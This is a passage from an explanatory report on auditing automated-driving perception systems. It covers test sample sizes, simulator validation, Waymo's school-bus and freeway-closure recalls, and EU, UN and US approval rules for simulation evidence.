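The needless braking has a different cause. In 22 of the 25 cases, the car braked beside a wheeled bin. Bins appear in 100 of the 500 simulated scenarios, so the car braked in 22% of the scenarios with bins. The auditor then drives the real car past 30 bins, and it never brakes. If it braked for 22% of real bins, the probability of passing all 30 without braking would be 0.78³⁰, or about 0.06%. The simulator draws bins with thin handles and shiny wheels, much like a pram's.

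After correcting the bins, the auditor reruns every test of version 2 that contained one, including those the car passed. The car now fails two pedestrian tests it had passed before. In the original runs, it had already been slowing for the bin when the pedestrian stepped out, so the simulator error that caused false alarms in other tests had hidden these failures.

The developer corrects the labels, adds images of pedestrians beside bins and produces version 3, which passes the regression tests. However, version 3 should be judged on newly drawn scenarios, and on more than 299 of them, because testing each new version adds another chance of a pass by luck. If ten successive versions all had a true failure rate of 1%, the probability that at least one would complete 299 runs without contact is 40%.

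The auditor can limit this by allowing a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third and so on. However many attempts follow, the total stays below 5%. The third attempt then needs

ln(0.00625) / ln(1 − 0.01) = 505 runs

Version 3 completes 505 runs in each of the three groups without contact and brakes needlessly in two of 500 runs. It also stops in 20 track runs with a pram and 20 with a wheelchair. The conclusion about the real car still depends on how well the paired results agree.

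### How the loop can deceive

#### Training on the audit's own scenarios

If the developer had received all 200 original pram scenarios and trained on them, the new version might fail one of those 200 but 14 of 200 new ones, because the network has learned particular streets and prams. To guard against this, the auditor describes the kind of failure, provides a few examples and keeps the rest secret. Drawing the known and secret scenarios at random from the same ranges makes their failure rates comparable, and a large gap then suggests that the system has learned the known scenarios in particular. A developer who sees enough verdicts can work out what the secret scenarios contain, so the auditor should replace some of them in every round.

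#### Tuning the simulator until it agrees

A simulator can match a set of real results for the wrong reason. Suppose the real car starts to brake after 1.1 seconds and the simulated car after 1.0. At 50 km/h, the real car then needs 29.1 metres to stop and the simulated one 27.7. An engineer can make the two agree by lowering the simulated deceleration from 7 to about 6.4 metres per second squared. But at 30 km/h the tuned simulator predicts a stopping distance of 13.8 metres, while the real car needs 14.1, so the simulation would wrongly show the car stopping in time for a pedestrian 14 metres ahead.

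The auditor should correct a model using only measurements of the part it represents, in this case the braking delay. The auditor should then check the corrected simulator against real runs not used for the correction, including runs at other speeds.

#### Lowering the threshold after a failure

When version 2 hit nine wheelchair users in 500 runs, the developer might have argued that such crossings are rare and that a limit of 3% would be enough. Some thresholds are wrong, so it is better to log changes to them than to ban changes. The log records the old and new values, the date, who asked for the change and why, and which results that person had already seen. The audit report then gives the verdict under both values.

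Narrowing the operational design domain can have the same effect as lowering a threshold. Excluding streets with parked cars would remove the pram failures, but it would also exclude most of the city. The log should therefore include every exclusion and an estimate of how much driving it removes.

#### Fixing one case and breaking another

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights then drove on because the software treated them as blocking the bus. The features predated the release, but the fault appeared only with the new prediction method. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.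 Waymo identified the cause in October and had updated all affected cars by 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

A regression suite therefore has to test behaviour that the developers did not intend to change. A useful test in this case would check that the car waits until the bus switches off its lights, because a test that ended when the car stopped would miss the fault.

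Waymo deployed the repair after what the filing calls "successful validation", but the filing does not describe the tests. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The number of incidents alone cannot show whether the repair worked, because the period after the update is much longer than the roughly two months before it. NHTSA would also need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period.

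### When to stop

The audit plan should state in advance what will end the testing. A system can reasonably pass once every finding has an established cause and a tested remedy, and one frozen software version has met every criterion on new scenarios. If the system is retrained later, any verdicts the retraining could affect need to be reassessed.

Random tests also give a rough estimate of how often further runs will produce new types of failure. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 4,000 random runs produced 12 types of failure and three of them appeared only once, about 3 in 4,000 further runs would produce a new type. The estimate covers only failures the simulator can produce, so it would not account for the pram problem if the simulator had no prams.

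The plan should also set a maximum number of attempts, after which the auditor rejects the system and asks for a redesign. Later attempts are harder to pass because they require more runs. A car that fails 0.2% of runs has a 55% chance of completing 299 without contact but only a 36% chance of completing 505. If time or money runs out before the limit is reached, the auditor must conclude that the developer has not shown compliance, rather than pass the system.

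### Process models for the whole loop

Engineers have long organised such work with the V-model. Its left arm runs from the requirements for the whole vehicle down to the design of single components. Its right arm runs back up from component tests to vehicle tests, and each test checks whether the specification at the same level on the left is met. The V-model fits learned components badly because much of their behaviour comes from data that no specification describes, and developers keep retraining them.

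Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, propose an iterative version that repeats the V with each refinement and gives real and synthetic data a formal place in it. They draw on three existing processes:

- VVM, a German research project, divides the operational design domain into types of scenario and links every test to a safety argument.
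- Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars are in service, then compares them with the operating record.
- Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars. More than 200 automatic triggers pick out discrepancies, which supply new training data and tests.

The researchers note that Tesla does not explain how it justifies moving from silent testing to driving. Their own model has little practical evidence, since they only sketch its use on an academic example. They also state that the model is not a complete safety assurance process leading to approval.

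Safe AI Engineering, a German project with 24 partners and a €34.5 million budget, is trying to work out such a process in detail, using a pedestrian detector as its example. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Safe AI Engineering* describes three use cases that progress from static scenes to complex moving traffic. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* adds that the partners will use real and synthetic data and link the results to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Both institutes describe aims and methods but give no measured results, so the project cannot yet show that its process makes a detector safer.

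*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a smaller project, in which a simulated car parks itself. The car's detector usually failed to recognise animals, which were absent from its training data. A separate monitor compared the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion, detected the inconsistency and signalled another component to stop the car. Esen and Liao describe new images of animals and retraining as the next step but give no results for a retrained detector. The project also used monitors to check for missing or contradictory requirements.

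### Monitoring in operation: Waymo's freeway closures

No test plan covers everything, so the loop has to continue once the cars are in service. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, which advertises the institute's consulting services, recommends tracking safety performance indicators and the assumptions behind the safety argument, and reopening that argument when set triggers are met. One such indicator might be how often the car brakes late, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

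Waymo's experience on freeways shows how hard it can be to close a finding. The company began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, had already pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so road closures were a known condition.

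| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in which cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | All driverless cars receive new software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
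| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed lanes and another over officers' hand signals |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events and the June update. In it, Waymo attributes the May events to its cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. An auditor would want to separate these two causes. If a simulated car still enters the closed lane when its planner receives the true positions of the cones, better recognition will not be enough. Someone then has to decide which hazards, if any, justify entering a closed lane, and the requirement should state that decision.

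Waymo changed how its cars recognize things and what they prioritize, and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also added ways to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more options for helping a car that had entered one.

These changes did not end the problem. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". It noted that the new incidents followed corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway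 rides in its other markets.

Both of Waymo's November recalls cover all 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

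Much less is public about how the events changed Waymo's tests. The recall report of 2 July describes new software and operating procedures but gives no scenarios, pass marks or failure rates. California wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, but the department's public statement sets no numerical threshold. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, which could supply such evidence. By the formula used for the pedestrian test, the cars would have to encounter 299 different closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1%. The closures would have to be different because seven cars meeting the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one.

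By contrast, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles than its human benchmark predicts, a difference of 841 crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives a 95% reduction for crashes with serious or fatal injuries. But Waymo excludes freeways from the human benchmark, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeway driving. The closed-lane events would not have raised Waymo's count of injury crashes on any road, because the company reports no collisions or injuries in them.

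The average also combines very different results. In Waymo's data through March, its cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 340 expected from the human benchmark. They were in 73 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 139 expected.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The crash record is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause less injury on city streets. To find out whether the next freeway fix works, an auditor needs to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered, for each software version.

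## What approval authorities require and how an auditor checks it

Before a manufacturer can sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union, it must give an approval authority its test scenarios, pass criteria and results, which Waymo's recall reports leave out. The authority examines and certifies the vehicle type, a procedure called type approval. It often appoints a testing organisation, called a technical service, to do the practical work. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect.

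### The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. It does not cover driver assistance or private cars that can drive themselves anywhere. A manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year across the EU.

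The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules to prepare for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars only. It limits these cars to 30 km/h and adds tests with an object placed in spots such as behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest road user the car can detect. The manufacturer specifies that size, so an auditor should check that it is small enough to cover a small child.

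Simulation can be part of the evidence, but it cannot replace the physical tests listed in the regulation. The authority must conduct or witness these tests itself, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and other test values. Track tests include a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h and a harmless object, such as a manhole cover, for which the car must not brake hard. Public-road tests cover junctions, roadworks and national traffic rules.

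The minimum for a hidden pedestrian is lower than the requirement in this report's running example. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that brakes from 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h would meet this minimum. The manufacturer must still show that the vehicle poses no more risk than a manually driven one in comparable service.

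The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for that overall comparison. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, by the formula for failure-free miles. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night would need about 2.3 years, so no authority can check the figure through test driving before approval. It has to judge the manufacturer's argument first and then monitor the vehicles' record in service.

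The authority therefore also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers its processes for design, testing, release and repair. A certificate for this system lasts at most three years. Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. It must also report overall performance every year, as rates per hour or per kilometre.

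### The UN framework

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. A Global Technical Regulation contains the same technical requirements for countries to write into national law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that those countries can use type approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

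Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected wait of about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from late July to object, so the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the vote on a document on interpreting the rules should follow in March.

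The UN rules require an audited safety management system, credible test tools, continuous monitoring after release, and evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the American law firm Sidley, points out that the draft sets no single performance figure and relies instead on a safety case, the structured argument for safety that UL 4600 also requires.

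Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages of Regulation 185 that require manufacturers to set targets for how much of the operational design domain their tests cover. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these requirements.

Combined coverage can hide how much of the evidence comes from simulation. Suppose a manufacturer divides its domain into five speed ranges, two light levels and three levels of rain, which makes 30 combinations. Simulation covers all 30, track tests cover six and road tests cover ten. Combined coverage is 100%, yet at least 14 combinations were tested only in simulation. An auditor should ask for a coverage figure for each kind of test.

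A separate United Nations regulation covers assistance systems that need an attentive driver, which neither the EU regulation nor Regulation 185 covers. It has its own annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

### The United States

American manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they do not need federal approval for the driving software or its simulator before sale. Most of those standards predate automated driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of them apply to new designs, including automated vehicles.

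Federal oversight depends more on what happens after deployment. NHTSA (2026) requires incident reports for automated driving systems and for level 2 driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. It has proposed extending this requirement for three years with lighter reporting. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

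NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Under the treaty, the United States should now start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot. Even if it adopts the full regulation, manufacturers could remain responsible for certification.

| | EU | UN framework | US federal rules |
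|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Allowed after a credibility assessment, but never as the only evidence | One of three kinds of test, with credibility criteria for the tools | No approval of tools |
| Track tests | The authority conducts or witnesses a minimum list | Part of the evidence for the safety case | No required test of the automated driving |
| Road tests | The authority conducts or witnesses a minimum list | Part of the evidence for the safety case | None required before sale |
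| Manufacturer's processes | Audit and a certificate for up to three years | Audit of the safety management system | No audit before sale |
| Reports from service | Immediate, monthly and yearly | Continuous monitoring and reporting | Incident reports |

### The credibility assessment, part by part

In the EU, a manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible before simulated results can count towards approval. It collects the evidence in a simulation handbook and keeps the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the tools. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on assessing the tools' credibility.

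#### Management of models and data

The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. If a model uses random numbers, its runs must be exactly repeatable. The manufacturer also documents the measurements behind each model and how engineers used them to tune it.

The auditor asks for a register with one line per simulated test. Each line gives the versions of the simulator, its models and the driving software, and the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence). A second list should show which measurements were used for tuning and which for checking. A register is weak if it records "simulator 7.3" but not the tyre settings, because an engineer could have changed the grip halfway through the tests without leaving a trace.

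#### Staff competence

The regulation distinguishes the people who validate the simulator from those who use it to test the vehicle, and the manufacturer has to justify its confidence in both groups. The auditor asks for the training records of those who signed the validation report and those who ran the tests. A company-wide quality-management certificate is weak evidence if nothing connects it to these people.

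The auditor can learn more from a short practical test. The auditor shows an analyst a simulated wet-road result from a tyre model that engineers checked only on dry asphalt, and asks whether the result can count as evidence. The analyst should notice the problem unprompted.

One ambiguous sentence in this part forbids the authority to "substitute its judgment" on competence "with that of the manufacturer". Literally, this means the authority may not simply adopt the manufacturer's opinion, but a manufacturer might cite it to argue that the authority cannot overrule that opinion. The authority and the manufacturer should agree on its meaning before the audit starts.

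#### Assumptions and limits

The manufacturer states what the simulator is for, what it leaves out and how far it may differ from reality. It also sorts its tools by how much each one influences the safety verdict and how badly people could be hurt if the tool is wrong. This sorting determines which tools need a full assessment, which need none and which are left to the assessor to decide.

The auditor should request a table that lists each model's validated range, such as speeds, road surfaces and rain intensities, next to the range in the tests. "The simulator has high fidelity" is a weak answer because it doesn't specify a range or a use. The auditor should also check that the permitted error is justified for the test. An error of 0.5 metres in stopping distance is tolerable when the simulated car stops 2.3 metres short of the pedestrian, but not when it stops 0.3 metres short.

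#### Verification of the code

Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and comes before checking whether those equations describe the real car. The regulation requires tests for programming faults, estimates of numerical error, and a sensitivity analysis to show which inputs affect the result most.

Braking is a simple example because the exact stopping distance is known. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared stops in 13.8 metres. A program that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and uses the speed at the start of each step gives 14.5 metres. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error falls from 0.7 metres to 0.07 metres.

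The auditor asks for such comparisons and for results at several step sizes. A statement that the supplier has tested the software is weak evidence, because the supplier does not know the manufacturer's settings. A sensitivity analysis that varies only one input at a time is also weak, because it misses combined errors.

#### Validation against physical tests

The manufacturer compares simulated and real results, using measures such as detection rate or when braking starts. It then estimates the total uncertainty and adds a safety margin where necessary. For example, if the stopping limit is 30 metres and simulated stopping distances could be 1.5 metres too short, the simulated car should have to stop within 28.5 metres to pass.

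The regulation sets no numerical limit for disagreement between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer has to propose one and justify it. The manufacturer may validate separate parts, such as the sensor models and the vehicle model, without testing the complete simulator. An auditor should insist on some paired tests of the complete simulator, because errors that are tolerable in each part can add up.

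To show that its simulator matches real tests, a manufacturer should provide a validation report with every pair of simulated and real runs, including those that matched poorly, and a dated record of the limits on how much they may differ. A single graph in which the simulated and real curves nearly overlap is weak evidence. A 12% limit is also weak evidence if the manufacturer set it after measuring a difference of 11%.

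### Drawing the sample

No auditor can check all the evidence, and under the EU regulation the authority is expected to use spot checks. The auditor, not the manufacturer, should choose what to check. In the following invented case, a manufacturer submits 20,000 simulated tests with 20 failures.

#### Rerunning simulated tests

To check the record, the auditor picks 299 tests at random from the register and reruns them on the stored simulator with the same seeds. If every verdict matches, the auditor has 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the recorded verdicts would change on a rerun. The reruns don't measure the simulator's accuracy.

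A second rerun with new seeds checks whether the original results were lucky. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, as reported, fewer than one in 3,000 such reruns would have four or more failures in 299 runs. If the auditor finds four or more, the reported rate is almost certainly too low.

Neither rerun can reveal tests that are missing from the register, so the auditor also asks for the job records of the computers that ran the simulations. If the records show 20,400 completed tests, the manufacturer has to explain the 400 that aren't in the register. In some of them, the simulation software may have crashed for harmless reasons. If all 400 were failures, the true simulated failure rate would be about 2%.

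#### Choosing physical tests independently

After the manufacturer has frozen the software, the auditor chooses perhaps 20 physical tests, some of them at random. The manufacturer simulates each test and gives the auditor its predictions before the car drives, so nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results.

Suppose the handbook claims that 90% of real stopping distances lie within 0.8 metres of the prediction. On average, two of the 20 tests should then fall outside that range. If five do, the claim is doubtful, because five or more would fall outside only about 4% of the time if the claim were true. The simulator can fail this check even when the car passes every test.

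#### Comparing versions

The simulator, the test car and the cars on sale should all run the same network. The EU regulation gives approved software an identification number, but the auditor should confirm that the number changes when retraining alters only the weights. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's entire contents, will show whether two copies differ.

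Converting a network to run on the car's computer also changes its hash, but for a legitimate reason. The auditor then runs both versions on the same recorded images and compares the detected objects and their timing. A few thousand images with pedestrians near the limit of detection are more informative than a million easy ones.

### Access and independence

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps its most confidential safety analysis but must open it for inspection, for example at its own offices. The regulation's part on credibility provides for document checks and physical tests. It does not expressly give the authority a right to operate the simulator, so the auditor should agree on access before the work begins.

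| Access | What the auditor can check | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the argument is complete and consistent | Results that the manufacturer left out |
| The manufacturer runs the auditor's scenarios | Behaviour in scenarios the manufacturer did not choose | Settings or software changed for the audit |
| The auditor runs the simulator on site | Versions, settings and repeatability | Errors in the models |
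| The auditor also uses an independent simulator | Whether the verdict depends on one tool | Errors that both simulators share |

On-site access to the simulator is a reasonable minimum when a safety claim depends mainly on simulation. It protects trade secrets, since no files leave the building, and lets the auditor change a scenario and see the result within minutes. If a manufacturer refuses access, the auditor should give more weight to physical tests and state the restriction in the verdict.

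Independence is harder to secure because manufacturers normally pay for their own assessments, and a technical service known for failing vehicles may lose customers. The fee should therefore not depend on the verdict, and nobody who helped build or validate the simulator should assess it.

Review by other authorities can also help. In the vehicle cybersecurity procedure GlobalAutoRegs describes, an authority shares information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and other authorities can comment. If authorities shared information about simulation tools in the same way, one that found a fault in a simulator could warn the others.

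### Could simulation replace more of the physical tests?

MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) reports that many people in industry, research and government want simulation to play a larger part in safety evidence. Manufacturers have good reasons to want this. Simulation is cheaper and less risky than physical testing, and not repeating physical tests whose results are already well understood leaves more track time for those whose results are in doubt.

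The University of York explains that some real-world vehicle tests will always be necessary because simulated tests suit known causes of trouble better than unknown ones. It accepts less real-world testing only where validation has shown that the simulation is faithful and its results are representative.

The other objection is that an authority cannot properly check a proprietary tool. The manufacturer built the tool, chose the validation data and wrote the handbook, and usually employs far more simulation specialists than the authority. An assessor may be able to confirm that the handbook contains every chapter, but not that the LiDAR model is accurate. If simulation replaced the physical tests, the authority would lose the evidence that depends least on the manufacturer.

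UN negotiators are working on rules to allow virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones across vehicle regulations. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have based a proposal on Regulation 185, while OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, has presented its own multi-layered approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved issues include levels of credibility, safety margins, and the qualifications of authorities and technical services.

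An authority can use blind predictions to settle this case by case. If a simulator has predicted the results of randomly chosen track tests within its stated error, the authority can reasonably accept simulation for further tests of the same kind within the same range. It should still select a few physical tests at random after each major update. For a new sensor or a new kind of weather, the manufacturer would have to validate the simulator this way again before using it in place of physical tests.

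### What the rules leave open about learned components

The EU regulation's only line specifically about learning requires manufacturers to document the data processing of any system that continues to learn. Most driving networks stop learning before release, so this line does not apply to them. The regulation requires perception to be robust against sensor faults and bad weather, but it has no rules on the choice of training images, the accuracy of their labels or the separation of training and test data. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but they are not required to be competent in machine learning.

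The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Act obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A UN working group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show how it determined the system's logic during development. In a learned component, that logic comes from training, so the auditor can use this clause to request the training records, the labelling instructions and the results of each retraining. The auditor can then check whether the datasets are independent, as the German catalogue requires.
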